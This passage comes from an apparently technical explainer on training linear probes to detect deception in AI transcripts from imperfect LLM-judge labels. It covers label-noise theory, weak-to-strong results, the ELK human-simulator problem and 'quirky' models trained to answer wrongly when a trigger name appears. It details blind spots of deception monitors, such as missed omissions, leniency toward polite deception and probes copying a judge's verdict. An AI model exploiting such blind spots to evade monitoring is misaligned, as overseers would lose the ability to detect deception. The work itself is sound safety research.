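1/(1 − α − β)² = 2.6

times as many examples. The true figure is slightly higher, because mixing honest transcripts into the positives also widens their spread. By this measure, the judge's 2,580 positive labels are worth about as much as 1,000 correct ones, even though 1,600 of them are correct. The probe would be better off if the 980 wrong ones were simply missing.

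### Why a small false-label rate is costly when positives are rare

The next table keeps the judge's error rates at 20% and 1% and varies only the true share of deceptive transcripts.

| Truly deceptive | Wrong positive labels (α) | Shrinkage (1 − α − β) | Examples needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.82 | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 10% | 0.88 | 1.3 times |
| 2% | 38% | 0.62 | 2.6 times |
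| 0.5% | 71% | 0.29 | 12 times |
| 0.1% | 93% | 0.07 | about 180 times |

When one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, the judge wrongly marks about ten honest transcripts as deceptive for each one that is, and only 7% of the positive labels are correct. The multiplier applies to the number of positive labels, which are already scarce.

False labels therefore do much more harm than misses. In the worked example, eliminating all 400 misses would lower the multiplier only from 2.6 to 2.2, whereas eliminating all 980 false labels would lower it to 1.01. A stricter judge can still be less useful, because it supplies fewer positive labels. A judge that missed half of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly marked 0.1% of the honest ones would have a multiplier of just 1.2, but its 1,098 positive labels would be equivalent to about 900 correct ones, slightly fewer than the original judge's.

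### How a probe can memorise flipped labels

The calculations so far assume enough data to average out the peculiarities of individual transcripts, but probes are often trained on far less. A linear probe with 3,584 weights and a constant can perfectly separate up to 3,585 examples however they are labeled, unless the activation vectors are specially aligned. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training transcripts is therefore no evidence that the labels are right, because the probe could have fitted random labels equally well.

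Training strongly pushes logistic regression to fit the wrong labels too, because when the probe gives the true class a probability of 99%, an example with a flipped label adds about 460 times as much loss as a correctly labelled one. Without a penalty on the weights, training keeps reducing this loss until every example is on the side that its label indicates. The features that deceptive transcripts share push a mislabelled one toward the deceptive side, so the probe has to fit its wrong label using features peculiar to that transcript, such as its topic or the names it mentions. The weights on those features then distort the scores of new transcripts.

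A difference of means can't memorise in this way, because every example of a class has the same fixed weight in the average. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses difference-of-means probes on activations with 2,304 dimensions, many more than it has training examples. To measure accuracy, it also computes a version that accounts for how activations vary together. It first reduces the activations to the 200 combinations of dimensions that vary most, which limits how much the probe can memorise. In logistic regression, the penalty on the weights also limits memorisation, and its strength largely determines how much a flipped label can influence the probe.

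### A dataset on which random flips defeat linear probes

More data does not always make logistic regression robust to random label errors. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, constructed a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which training with randomly flipped labels produces a classifier no better than a coin toss. Their result covers any convex potential, including the logistic loss. For labels y = ±1 and a score s, a convex potential is a smooth, convex loss that depends only on the product ys, never rises as ys grows, and approaches zero for confident correct answers.

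The dataset has four examples, all truly positive, with two activations each. A scale factor, set to 0.02 in the table, determines how small three of the examples are. The table shows the scores given by logistic regression with no constant b, trained on unlimited data with 10% of labels flipped at random.

| Example | Activations | Copies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 |
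| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 |
| Penaliser | (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 |

The first activation is positive in every example, so a probe that used it alone would classify all four correctly. But with 10% of labels flipped, the average loss on any single example is lowest at a score of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. A weight of 2.2 on the first activation gives the large-margin example that score but leaves the other three at 0.04. Raising those three to 2.2 would take a weight of 110. The large-margin example would then score 110 and add 110 to the loss each time its label was flipped.

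Training therefore gives the first activation a weight of only 2.45 and the second a weight of 9.27. The large second weight raises the puller's score a lot, because the puller's second activation is five times as large as a penaliser's, and it lowers the two penalisers' scores by less. But the penalisers' scores started close to zero, so they end up negative, and the probe misclassifies two of the four examples. Long and Servedio prove that for every convex potential and every flip rate between 0 and 50%, some value of the scale factor has this effect. Stopping training early doesn't prevent it, and with a slightly different dataset, neither does a fixed limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

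They also tested a larger version with 4,000 examples, 21 features that are each +1 or −1, and 10% of labels flipped. A majority vote of the features gives the correct class every time. Three boosting algorithms, which build a weighted vote step by step, had average training errors of 27% to 33%, with the one that uses the logistic loss at 30%.

The theorem shows that bad datasets exist, but it doesn't show that activations resemble them. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that the four-example version also depends on leaving out the constant b. Since all four examples are positive, a probe with a constant could classify them correctly by calling everything positive. But a constant doesn't always fix the problem. If we add a mirror image of each example with a negative label, the best constant is zero by symmetry and the weights come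 out as before.

The more important condition is that the classifier is linear. A linear probe can't lower the score of the large-margin example without also lowering the others. A more flexible classifier could give every example a score of 2.2 and get them all right. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, conclude that the restriction to linear separators causes the failure, not the loss or the training algorithm. This helps little with probes, because most of them are linear, and more flexible ones have more capacity to memorise flipped labels when training data is scarce.

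### The unhinged loss and strong penalties

Van Rooyen and colleagues kept the linear classifier and changed the loss. Their unhinged loss is

ℓ(y, s) = 1 − ys

It is the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − ys), without the floor at zero. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ)(1 − ys) + ρ(1 + ys) = 1 − (1 − 2ρ)ys

Flipping labels therefore makes the loss less sensitive to the score but doesn't change which scores are best, as long as ρ is below one half. In the large-margin example above, a flipped label still adds a large loss at a high score, but the correct labels now reduce the total by a matching amount, which they couldn't do if the loss had a floor at zero. Apart from scaling and added constants, this loss is the only convex one for which random flips at equal rates never change the ordering of classifiers.

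Because the unhinged loss has no lower limit, it needs a bound or a penalty on the weights. With the usual penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w, the minimum is at

w = (1/λ) × the average of yx

If the classes are the same size, this average is half the difference between the class means. The unhinged loss therefore produces the difference-of-means probe, which is why that probe tolerates random flips. With unequal classes, the average is πμ₁ − (1 − π)μ₀, and at π = 0.02 the honest transcripts almost completely determine it. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, another 2015 paper, van Rooyen and colleagues note that the plain unhinged loss also loses its protection when the two error rates differ. Giving each class equal weight restores both the protection and the factor 1 − α − β. A team with rare positives should therefore average each class separately before subtracting.

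A strong penalty on the squared weights makes other losses behave in much the same way. It keeps all the scores near zero, where any smooth loss is close to a straight line. For logistic regression, the line is

ln(1 + e⁻ʸˢ) ≈ ln 2 − ys/2

which is the unhinged loss apart from its scale and a constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the direction of the weights approaches the unhinged solution. So a single setting can take logistic regression from a probe that memorises flipped labels to something close to an average of the examples, which can't memorise them.

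A probe with this robustness can still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio (2021) replied in *The perils of being unhinged* with another small dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Every example is positive, with a quarter at (1, 0), a quarter near (0, 1), and half at a point close to the origin such as (0.05, −0.1). The average of these vectors points up and to the right because the two long vectors outweigh the short one, so the examples near the origin get a negative score. The unhinged probe is therefore wrong about half the examples even when every label is correct. Random flips make it no worse, so it still meets van Rooyen and colleagues' definition of robustness.

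The unhinged loss fails here because it falls as much when an already correct score improves as when a wrong one does. Long and Servedio acknowledge that it has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, where such extreme differences in length may be less common. Correcting for how activations vary together can help. A squared-error fit does this by multiplying the average of yx by a matrix that depends only on the activations, so random flips still change only the length of the weights. But this correction isn't guaranteed to work, and it also misclassifies the examples near the origin in the three-point dataset.

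Van Rooyen and colleagues found both effects in their experiments. They flipped training labels in several small public datasets, trained linear classifiers on the noisy data and measured the error on clean test data. The table gives the average error over 125 trials for two of the datasets.

| Labels flipped | Iris: hinge | Iris: unhinged | Housing: hinge | Housing: unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
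| 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% | 14% | 9% |

On the housing data, even the hinge loss lost only one percentage point of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong. On another dataset, the unhinged classifier had an error of 19% with clean labels, compared with 5% for the hinge loss, and it did better only once 20% of the labels were flipped. These comparisons probably make the hinge loss look weaker than it is, since the penalty appears to have been close to zero. A stronger penalty would have moved the hinge loss solution towards the unhinged one.

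### Random flips on 113 probing datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest test of random label errors on language-model activations. The paper examines whether probes built on sparse-autoencoder features cope better with difficult data than probes built directly on activations. This is plausible because a probe that can combine only a few meaningful features should have less freedom to fit flipped labels.

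The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The activations came from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They trained on up to 1,024 examples per task and flipped a share of the training labels at random, from 0% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. They did not flip the test labels, which averaged 1,945 per task. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. For each task, they picked the 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted logistic regression to those.

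In their experiments with plentiful, scarce and unbalanced data, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the highest validation AUROC. They then tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on the test set. With plenty of clean, balanced data, this procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

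The procedure relies on validation data that resembles the test data, but here the validation labels were flipped too. Random flips don't favour any method on average, but they make real differences harder to detect. At a flip rate of 40% with balanced classes, the factor 1 − α − β is 0.2, so a true difference of 0.05 in AUROC shrinks to 0.01. With 1,024 examples, the validation set has only about 205, so each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.04. Some of that error cancels when methods are compared, because they are all scored on the same examples. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the choice of method is arbitrary. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a practitioner with such noisy labels would use the method that had worked best elsewhere, so for label noise they compared ordinary logistic regression directly with the 128-feature probe.

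The sparse-autoencoder probe had no average advantage at any flip rate. It did better on many tasks, and about as often at every flip rate, but across the 113 tasks it did worse as noise increased. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Noise may hurt this probe because flipped labels also affect which features are chosen. At a 40% flip rate, the difference between the class averages of a relevant feature shrinks to a fifth, and with 16,000 candidates and about a thousand examples, some irrelevant features will differ by that much by chance.

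The standard baseline, logistic regression, was also well suited to noisy labels. It could use any of ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude, and strong penalties push it towards a difference of means. But choosing a strength normally requires validation labels, so noise could still have led to a poor choice. The study compares the two kinds of probe with each other and does not test whether the performance of either declines at the rate theory predicts.

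The result reversed the team's earlier finding. In a preliminary post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had reported that sparse-autoencoder probes won on more than 40% of datasets with 30% of labels flipped, and on more than 60% at higher rates. When the full study came out, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described their results as "now substantially more negative". The interpretability company Goodfire reports that such probes outperformed other methods under label noise when it built a detector of personal data for the technology company Rakuten. That report covers one task and comes from a company describing its own product. It is compatible with a study in which these probes won on some tasks but not on average.

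### Searching a dataset for wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also used probes to look for existing label errors in CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One sparse-autoencoder feature responded to ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that activated this feature but were labelled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Ordinary logistic regression could find such sentences too, and "Rub the cloth on the baby torn." was among those it was most confident about.

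To estimate how common the errors were, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote, which disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. When CoLA's creators ran a similar check with native speakers, the disagreement was 13%. The higher figure probably includes mistakes by the language models, which rejected the slightly literary but correct sentence "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did".

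The researchers then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Logistic regression, the 128-feature probe and the single feature were all about as accurate as the original labels. If a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random, a good probe should have averaged out the errors and done better than the labels it was trained on. The probes did not, which suggests that the errors follow a pattern the probes learned, although grammaticality may just be hard to read from the activations at the last token.

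The single feature did best and logistic regression worst on the sentences whose original labels the majority vote had rejected. This fits the idea that more flexible probes learn more of the label errors, but the comparison is biased. The original label is wrong by definition there, so any classifier scores better by disagreeing with it, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

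## What does a probe learn when the errors follow a pattern?

The judge in the worked example misses 400 of the 2,000 deceptive transcripts. If it misses them at random, a probe with enough training data can still rank the transcripts correctly. Suppose instead it catches all 1,600 transcripts that contain outright lies and misses all 400 that mislead by omission. The label miss rate is still 20% and the false-label rate 1%, but more data no longer helps because every new omission is also labeled "honest".

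The next table gives the probability of a positive label for each kind of transcript. A very flexible probe would learn these probabilities from unlimited data if the activations revealed which kind of transcript the model was processing.

| Transcript | Misses at random | Misses all omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Omission | 0.80 | 0 |
| Honest | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the judge misses deceptive transcripts at random, both kinds of deception score above honest transcripts, and the AUROC against the true labels is 1. When the judge misses all the omissions, the AUROC is 0.80. The omissions then score below the honest transcripts, because the judge sometimes marks an honest transcript as deceptive but never marks an omission as deceptive. To catch any omissions, the team would have to flag all 98,000 honest transcripts too.

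A linear probe can't follow the labels this closely, which may be an advantage. Let d_L be the average activation vector of the outright lies minus that of the honest transcripts, and d_O the same difference for omissions. A difference-of-means probe then has the weights

w = 0.49 d_L + 0.12 d_O (misses at random)

w = 0.62 d_L − 0.004 d_O (misses all omissions)

In the second case the coefficient on omissions is close to zero, because 400 omissions barely move the average of 97,420 negative labels. The effect is almost the same as deleting the omissions from the training data. The probe will still catch omissions if they shift the activations in much the same direction as lies do. Otherwise it will score them like honest transcripts.

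The damage is greater when deception is common. If half of the transcripts were deceptive, with one omission for every four lies as before, omissions would make up 17% of the negative labels. Their coefficient would be −0.17, and the probe would count signs of omission as evidence of honesty.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, developed a theory that covers both random and patterned errors. It compares p(x), the true probability that an example with activations x is positive, with p̃(x), the probability that its observed label is positive. For two classes, the relative signal strength is

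M(x) = max{ (p̃(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), 0 }

The denominator measures how strongly the true labels at x favour one class, and the numerator measures the same for the observed labels. A value of 1 means the observed labels favour the correct class as strongly as the true labels do. The value is 0 where the observed labels favour the wrong class, so the best classifier for the observed labels makes the wrong choice there.

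The table applies the formula to several of the judges described so far, for transcripts whose true class is certain from the activations.

| Transcript | Chance of a wrong label | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1% | 0.98 |
| Outright lie | 5% | 0.90 |
| Any deception, missed at random | 20% | 0.60 |
| Omission | 45% | 0.10 |
| Omission | 80% | 0 |

When the true class is always certain, the correct class is the more likely observed label everywhere as long as every error probability is below one half, a bound that theorists often assume. Ambiguous transcripts need a stricter condition. With the judge's random errors, for example, the signal strength is zero for transcripts with a 50% to 62% chance of being deceptive, the same ones that a 50% cut-off misses. Zhu and colleagues prove that the correct class is always the more likely label, whatever the true probabilities,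 only if both classes have the same error rate at each point and that rate is below one half. The rate may differ between points.

### How much error remains with unlimited data

The main theorems concern excess error, which is how much more often a classifier is wrong than the best possible classifier using the same activations. Let ε be the largest share of examples on which the relative signal strength may be κ or less, and let n be the number of training labels. With two classes, no learning method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an expected excess error below

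ε/2 + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the team collects more labels, although a signal strength of 0.1 requires about 100 times as many labels as a signal strength of 1. The first term never shrinks. In the low-signal region, the labels may point to the wrong class, and nothing in the data shows whether they do. Tossing a coin there would give the right answer half the time, which is where ε/2 comes from.

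The simplest method comes close to this limit. It ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. Apart from logarithmic factors, its expected excess error is at most

ε + (C/κ)√(V/n)

where C is another constant and V measures the flexibility of the classifier. For a linear probe, V is the number of weights plus one.

The argument for this upper bound is short. At any point x, choosing the wrong class adds |2p(x) − 1| to the true error and |2p̃(x) − 1| to the disagreement with the observed labels. Where the signal strength is above κ, the added disagreement is more than κ times the added error, so a classifier that fits the observed labels nearly as well as possible can't have much excess error there. On the remaining examples, the classifier may be wrong every time, which adds at most ε. The coin toss would do better on those examples, but using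 it requires knowing which examples have a weak signal.

These results make several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the examples on which the classifier will be used.
- The best classifier for the observed labels is one that the chosen method can represent. For a linear probe, this means that a flat boundary must separate the activations where p̃ is above one half from those where it is below.
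- Training minimises the number of disagreements. Logistic regression minimises a different loss, and Long and Servedio's dataset shows that it can fail even when every label has a positive signal.
- The learner knows nothing about the errors beyond ε and κ. A team with an audit sample, or with known error rates, has information that the lower bound rules out.

The upper bound is also loose for probes of realistic size. With 100,000 labels and the 3,584-weight probe described earlier, √(V/n) is 0.19, while a monitor that never flags anything is wrong on only 2% of the transcripts.

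Even without that term, a probe with a small excess error can fail seriously. The omissions make up 0.4% of the transcripts, so if the judge misses all of them, ε is 0.004 and the bound allows at most 0.4 percentage points of excess error. A probe that reaches this limit misses one-fifth of all deception. The theorems count every mistake equally, so they do little to limit errors on a rare class.

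Zhu and colleagues used photographs to test the advice to ignore label noise. They fitted logistic regression to features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which is very similar to fitting a linear probe to activations. Human annotators had sorted the photographs into ten classes, and in the noisiest version 40.21% of the labels were wrong. The classifier was still correct on 95.71% of clean test images, compared with 96.34% for the best specialised method. On four less noisy versions it reached about 98.7% and beat the specialised methods. On a dataset with 100 classes it scored 83.17%, while the best specialised method scored 73.79%.

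To see why so many errors did so little damage, researchers trained one classifier on clean labels and another on noisy ones, then compared the predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the noisy labels favoured the wrong class on at most 4% of images. Having ten classes helps because the errors can be spread over nine wrong answers, leaving the correct one as the most likely label. If the errors are spread evenly, the correct answer stays the most likely until 90% of the labels are wrong. For a deception probe, which has only one wrong answer, the limit is 50%.

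### Random and patterned errors at the same accuracy

The most direct comparison comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI as an analogy for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

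(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. When GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

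In one experiment, the researchers controlled which errors a student probe could copy from its teacher. They took activations for SciQ, a set of science questions, from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The teacher was a linear probe that used only the first k activations and was trained on 10,000 examples. It labelled another 13,000 examples, and the student learned from those labels using all the activations. The student could therefore reproduce every one of the teacher's mistakes by ignoring the extra activations.

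The student was barely more accurate than its teacher. It also agreed with the teacher's labels much more often than those labels were correct, so it had copied many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the teacher's error rate. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels.

They also combined the two by adding random flips to the labels from a teacher that used 300 activations. The student was nearly as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the patterned ones. This matches the calculation for the worked example. The test used logistic regression on language-model activations, so the result is unusually relevant to probes.

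The kind of pattern also affects how quickly a model learns the errors. When the researchers fine-tuned whole models and put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student models learned those errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With randomly flipped labels, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The most extreme case added the teacher's verdict to each prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra loss term that rewards students for confident predictions had recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks, but it recovered only 0.046 here. Real transcripts could contain similar cues. For example, if an earlier monitor has left its verdict in an agent's context, a probe can learn to read off that verdict.

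### Errors that are hard to read from the activations

A probe can copy an error only if something in the activations indicates when the labeller makes it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for linear probes trained with squared error on unlimited data. They split the labeller's error into e∥, the part that some linear function of the activations can reproduce, and e⊥, the part that none can. They split the truth in the same way, with f⊥ for the part that is out of the probe's reach. The average squared errors are then

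labeller: ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

probe: ‖e∥‖² + ‖f⊥‖²

The probe learns all of e∥, the part of the labeller's error it can express, and filters out e⊥, the part it can't. Its error is lower than the labeller's if the errors it can't express are larger than the part of the truth it can't express. In one of the paper's examples, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but a student trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

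A probe can learn a pattern in the errors only if the activations reflect that pattern. If a judge mislabels every seventh transcript in a file, the errors are regular, but the activations contain no trace of the pattern, so the errors are effectively random for the probe. If the judge mislabels hedged text instead, the pattern is much more likely to be visible in the activations, because hedging is a property of the text the model has just read. An LLM judge reads the same text as the monitored model, so many of the features that mislead the judge should also be readable from the model's activations.

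Unlabelled transcripts aren't enough to determine how much of the labeller's error a probe will learn. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labels, the activations and the trained student are all identical and only the truth differs. In one case the student's squared error is 3 lower than the labeller's, and in the other it is 1 higher. A modest number of correct labels is enough to tell such cases apart, because whether the student has a lower error than the labeller depends on only one unknown quantity. Li and Cai's experiments use only synthetic data, and their theory doesn't cover logistic loss.

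In the OpenAI experiments, many of the teachers' errors were hard for students to copy. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often, even though they had more capacity to fit them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge. For example, a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%, provided each has learned things the other hasn't. By the same reasoning, using a judge closely related to the monitored model is risky, because the two are likely to be wrong about the same transcripts.

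It also matters how easily the true concept can be read from the model's activations. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained linear heads on 154 checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open models. Much smaller models supplied the labels for which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful. Heads on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the labeller. Heads on later checkpoints beat it, and then their performance levelled off. On the harmlessness data, the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on a Pythia checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the heads trained on the smaller models' labels did. This is a correlation across checkpoints of one model, but it fits the idea that a classifier can overcome bad labels when the true concept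 is easy to read.

The levelling off also appears in their theory. They prove a limit on how far the student ends up from the truth, which includes a term proportional to the square of the labeller's systematic bias, and more training does not remove that term. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that, in regression, training on biased labels doesn't converge to the true function.

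Training for longer can reduce accuracy. In the OpenAI experiments, accuracy often rose and then fell as the student began to fit its teacher's errors, sometimes during the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding the peak required true labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that, with plentiful data, a small neural network can correct its teacher's labels early in training, and they observe that it may lose this benefit later. Developers usually train logistic regression probes to convergence, which rules out early stopping. A strong penalty on the weights has a similar effect to stopping early, but it protects only against errors that the penalised weights can't express.

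Another problem arises when the labeller works on a different mix of examples from the one it learned on. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely partly on a misleading cue, such as one that recognises cows by the pasture behind them. The cue fails for a minority of examples, such as cows in a desert. If that minority is equally common in the teacher's training data and the student's, the student beats its teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain over the teacher tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Developers create this kind of mismatch when they tune a judge on a balanced benchmark and then run it on ordinary traffic.

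### The truth or the labeller's opinion?

A probe trained on imperfect labels may learn to predict what the labeller would say instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The system's internal state may record that somebody has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. To find out, people train a reporter, which reads that state and answers questions about it. They can label only simple cases, in which they are sure what happened.

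Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates the information inside the system into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the labels are all correct, both reporters fit them perfectly, and training could produce either. Whenever a person mislabels an example, the human simulator fits the label better because it reproduces the mistake.

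A probe is a very simple reporter, and it can have this problem if some direction in the activations matches the judge's verdicts better than the truth does, even without an internal model of the judge. In the worked example, we can count how many of the 100,000 labels each of two perfect detectors would contradict.

| Detector | Judge misses at random | Judge misses all omissions |
|---|---|---|
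| All deception | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Outright lies only | 1,620 | 980 |

With random misses, training favours the detector that the team wants. When the judge misses only omissions, training favours the one that ignores them.

A team can tell the direct translator from the human simulator only on transcripts that the judge gets wrong and for which the team has another source of truth. A test set labelled by the same judge gives the higher score to the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a way to construct suitable examples by finding two situations that look identical to the labeller but differ in fact, such as a safe diamond and a stolen one with a hacked camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, but the direct translator can give different answers.

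Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this design with two models that gave the same denial, although only one was lying. However, the models were trained differently, so the probe that separated their denials might have detected a difference other than lying.

### Probes on models that give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets to create 96 models whose outputs sometimes differ from the truth. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

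The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct label and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to follow either. They tested them on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the untruthful and the truthful contexts. When they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, that method recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87.

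Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's above-chance performance on the training distribution.

These results show that a model can represent the correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the probes in the main tests were trained on correct labels, so the 89% does not measure what happens when the labeller is biased. In a less prominent comparison, used to set the lower end of the gap, the researchers trained probes on Bob's wrong labels, using last-layer activations. On Bob's hard questions, these probes had an average AUROC of only 0.53 against the truth, whereas probes trained on correct labels in the same contexts reached about 0.86. The activations therefore contained information about the truth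 that the probes trained on wrong labels did not learn to use. On a task about squaring numbers, those probes had an AUROC of 0.26, so they usually ranked wrong answers above right ones.

Bob's errors are especially easy for a probe to copy in this setting, because fine-tuning had taught the models to produce his answers. An outside judge's errors will often be harder for a probe to pick up. Even in this setting, probes did not always copy the errors. For state and provincial capitals, Bob picks the largest city in the region, and probes trained on those labels still had an AUROC of 0.89 against the truth, with a ceiling of 0.93. The models had difficulty learning that rule, and many of Bob's labels were probably right anyway, since the largest city is often the capital.

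### When another feature is more prominent than the truth

A probe can learn the wrong concept even if nobody has given it a wrong label. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for tasks on which human labels are unreliable. Some of the methods use no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Another method trains a probe on a much easier task with correct labels, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the probe will also work on the harder tasks. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used the 70-billion-parameter version.

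Canavan and colleagues began with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The added sentence lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. They suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three features to the model, so methods find it most easily.

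On a collection of political statements, every method did well when the prompt asked which side of politics a statement came from. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exceptions were combinations of many probes built from the directions along which the activations vary most. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

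These features were unrelated to the truth in the mathematics and political data, so learning them did not help the methods. If a judge's errors correlated with such a feature, training on its labels would make a probe more likely to learn that feature. For example, if a judge is lenient toward politely worded deception, a probe can match its labels better by measuring politeness.

The second set of tests varied the share of safe examples in the training data, because monitors often have to learn from data in which the behaviour of interest is very rare. The examples were sequences of computer commands, and 50%, 99% or 100% of them were safe. At 99% and 100%, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75 for detecting malicious commands. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, and the mix could not affect it because it was never trained on the command data. On the smaller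 model it reached only 0.67, although 0.75 was possible there with balanced data.

On the mathematics problems, the effect of imbalance depended on its direction. Contrast-consistent search worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. A team whose data is almost all good behaviour is closer to the second case.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the values. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% if scores were equally spread out on both kinds of statement. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no method without target-task labels reached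 a share of 60%. Mixing mathematics with politics is artificial, and some methods reacted to the difference between the two datasets. Still, an extreme score was weak evidence that a question had a correct answer.

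## What if nobody can say which label is right?

The worked example assumes that every transcript has a correct label, and that exactly 2,000 of the 100,000 are deceptive. But researchers disagree about what the correct label is for deception, and in some cases there may not be one.

In this example, the judge catches every outright lie but misses all 400 omissions. If the model was playing a character at the user's request in 500 of the 1,600 lies, the judge's error rates depend on whether omissions and role-play count as deception.

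| What counts as deception | Truly deceptive | Label miss rate (ρ₁) | Wrong positive labels (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and omissions, including role-play | 2,000 | 20% | 38% |
| Lies only, including role-play | 1,600 | 0% | 38% |
| Lies and omissions, excluding role-play | 1,500 | 27% | 57% |
| Lies only, excluding role-play | 1,100 | 0% | 57% |

The judge's labels are the same in every row. A team can settle part of the problem by writing down a definition, but many definitions of deception refer to what the model believed or intended. If nobody can find that out, the correct label is unknown. Careful relabelling can correct mistakes, but if the model had no definite belief or intention, there is no correct label to find.

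### Why deception is hard to label

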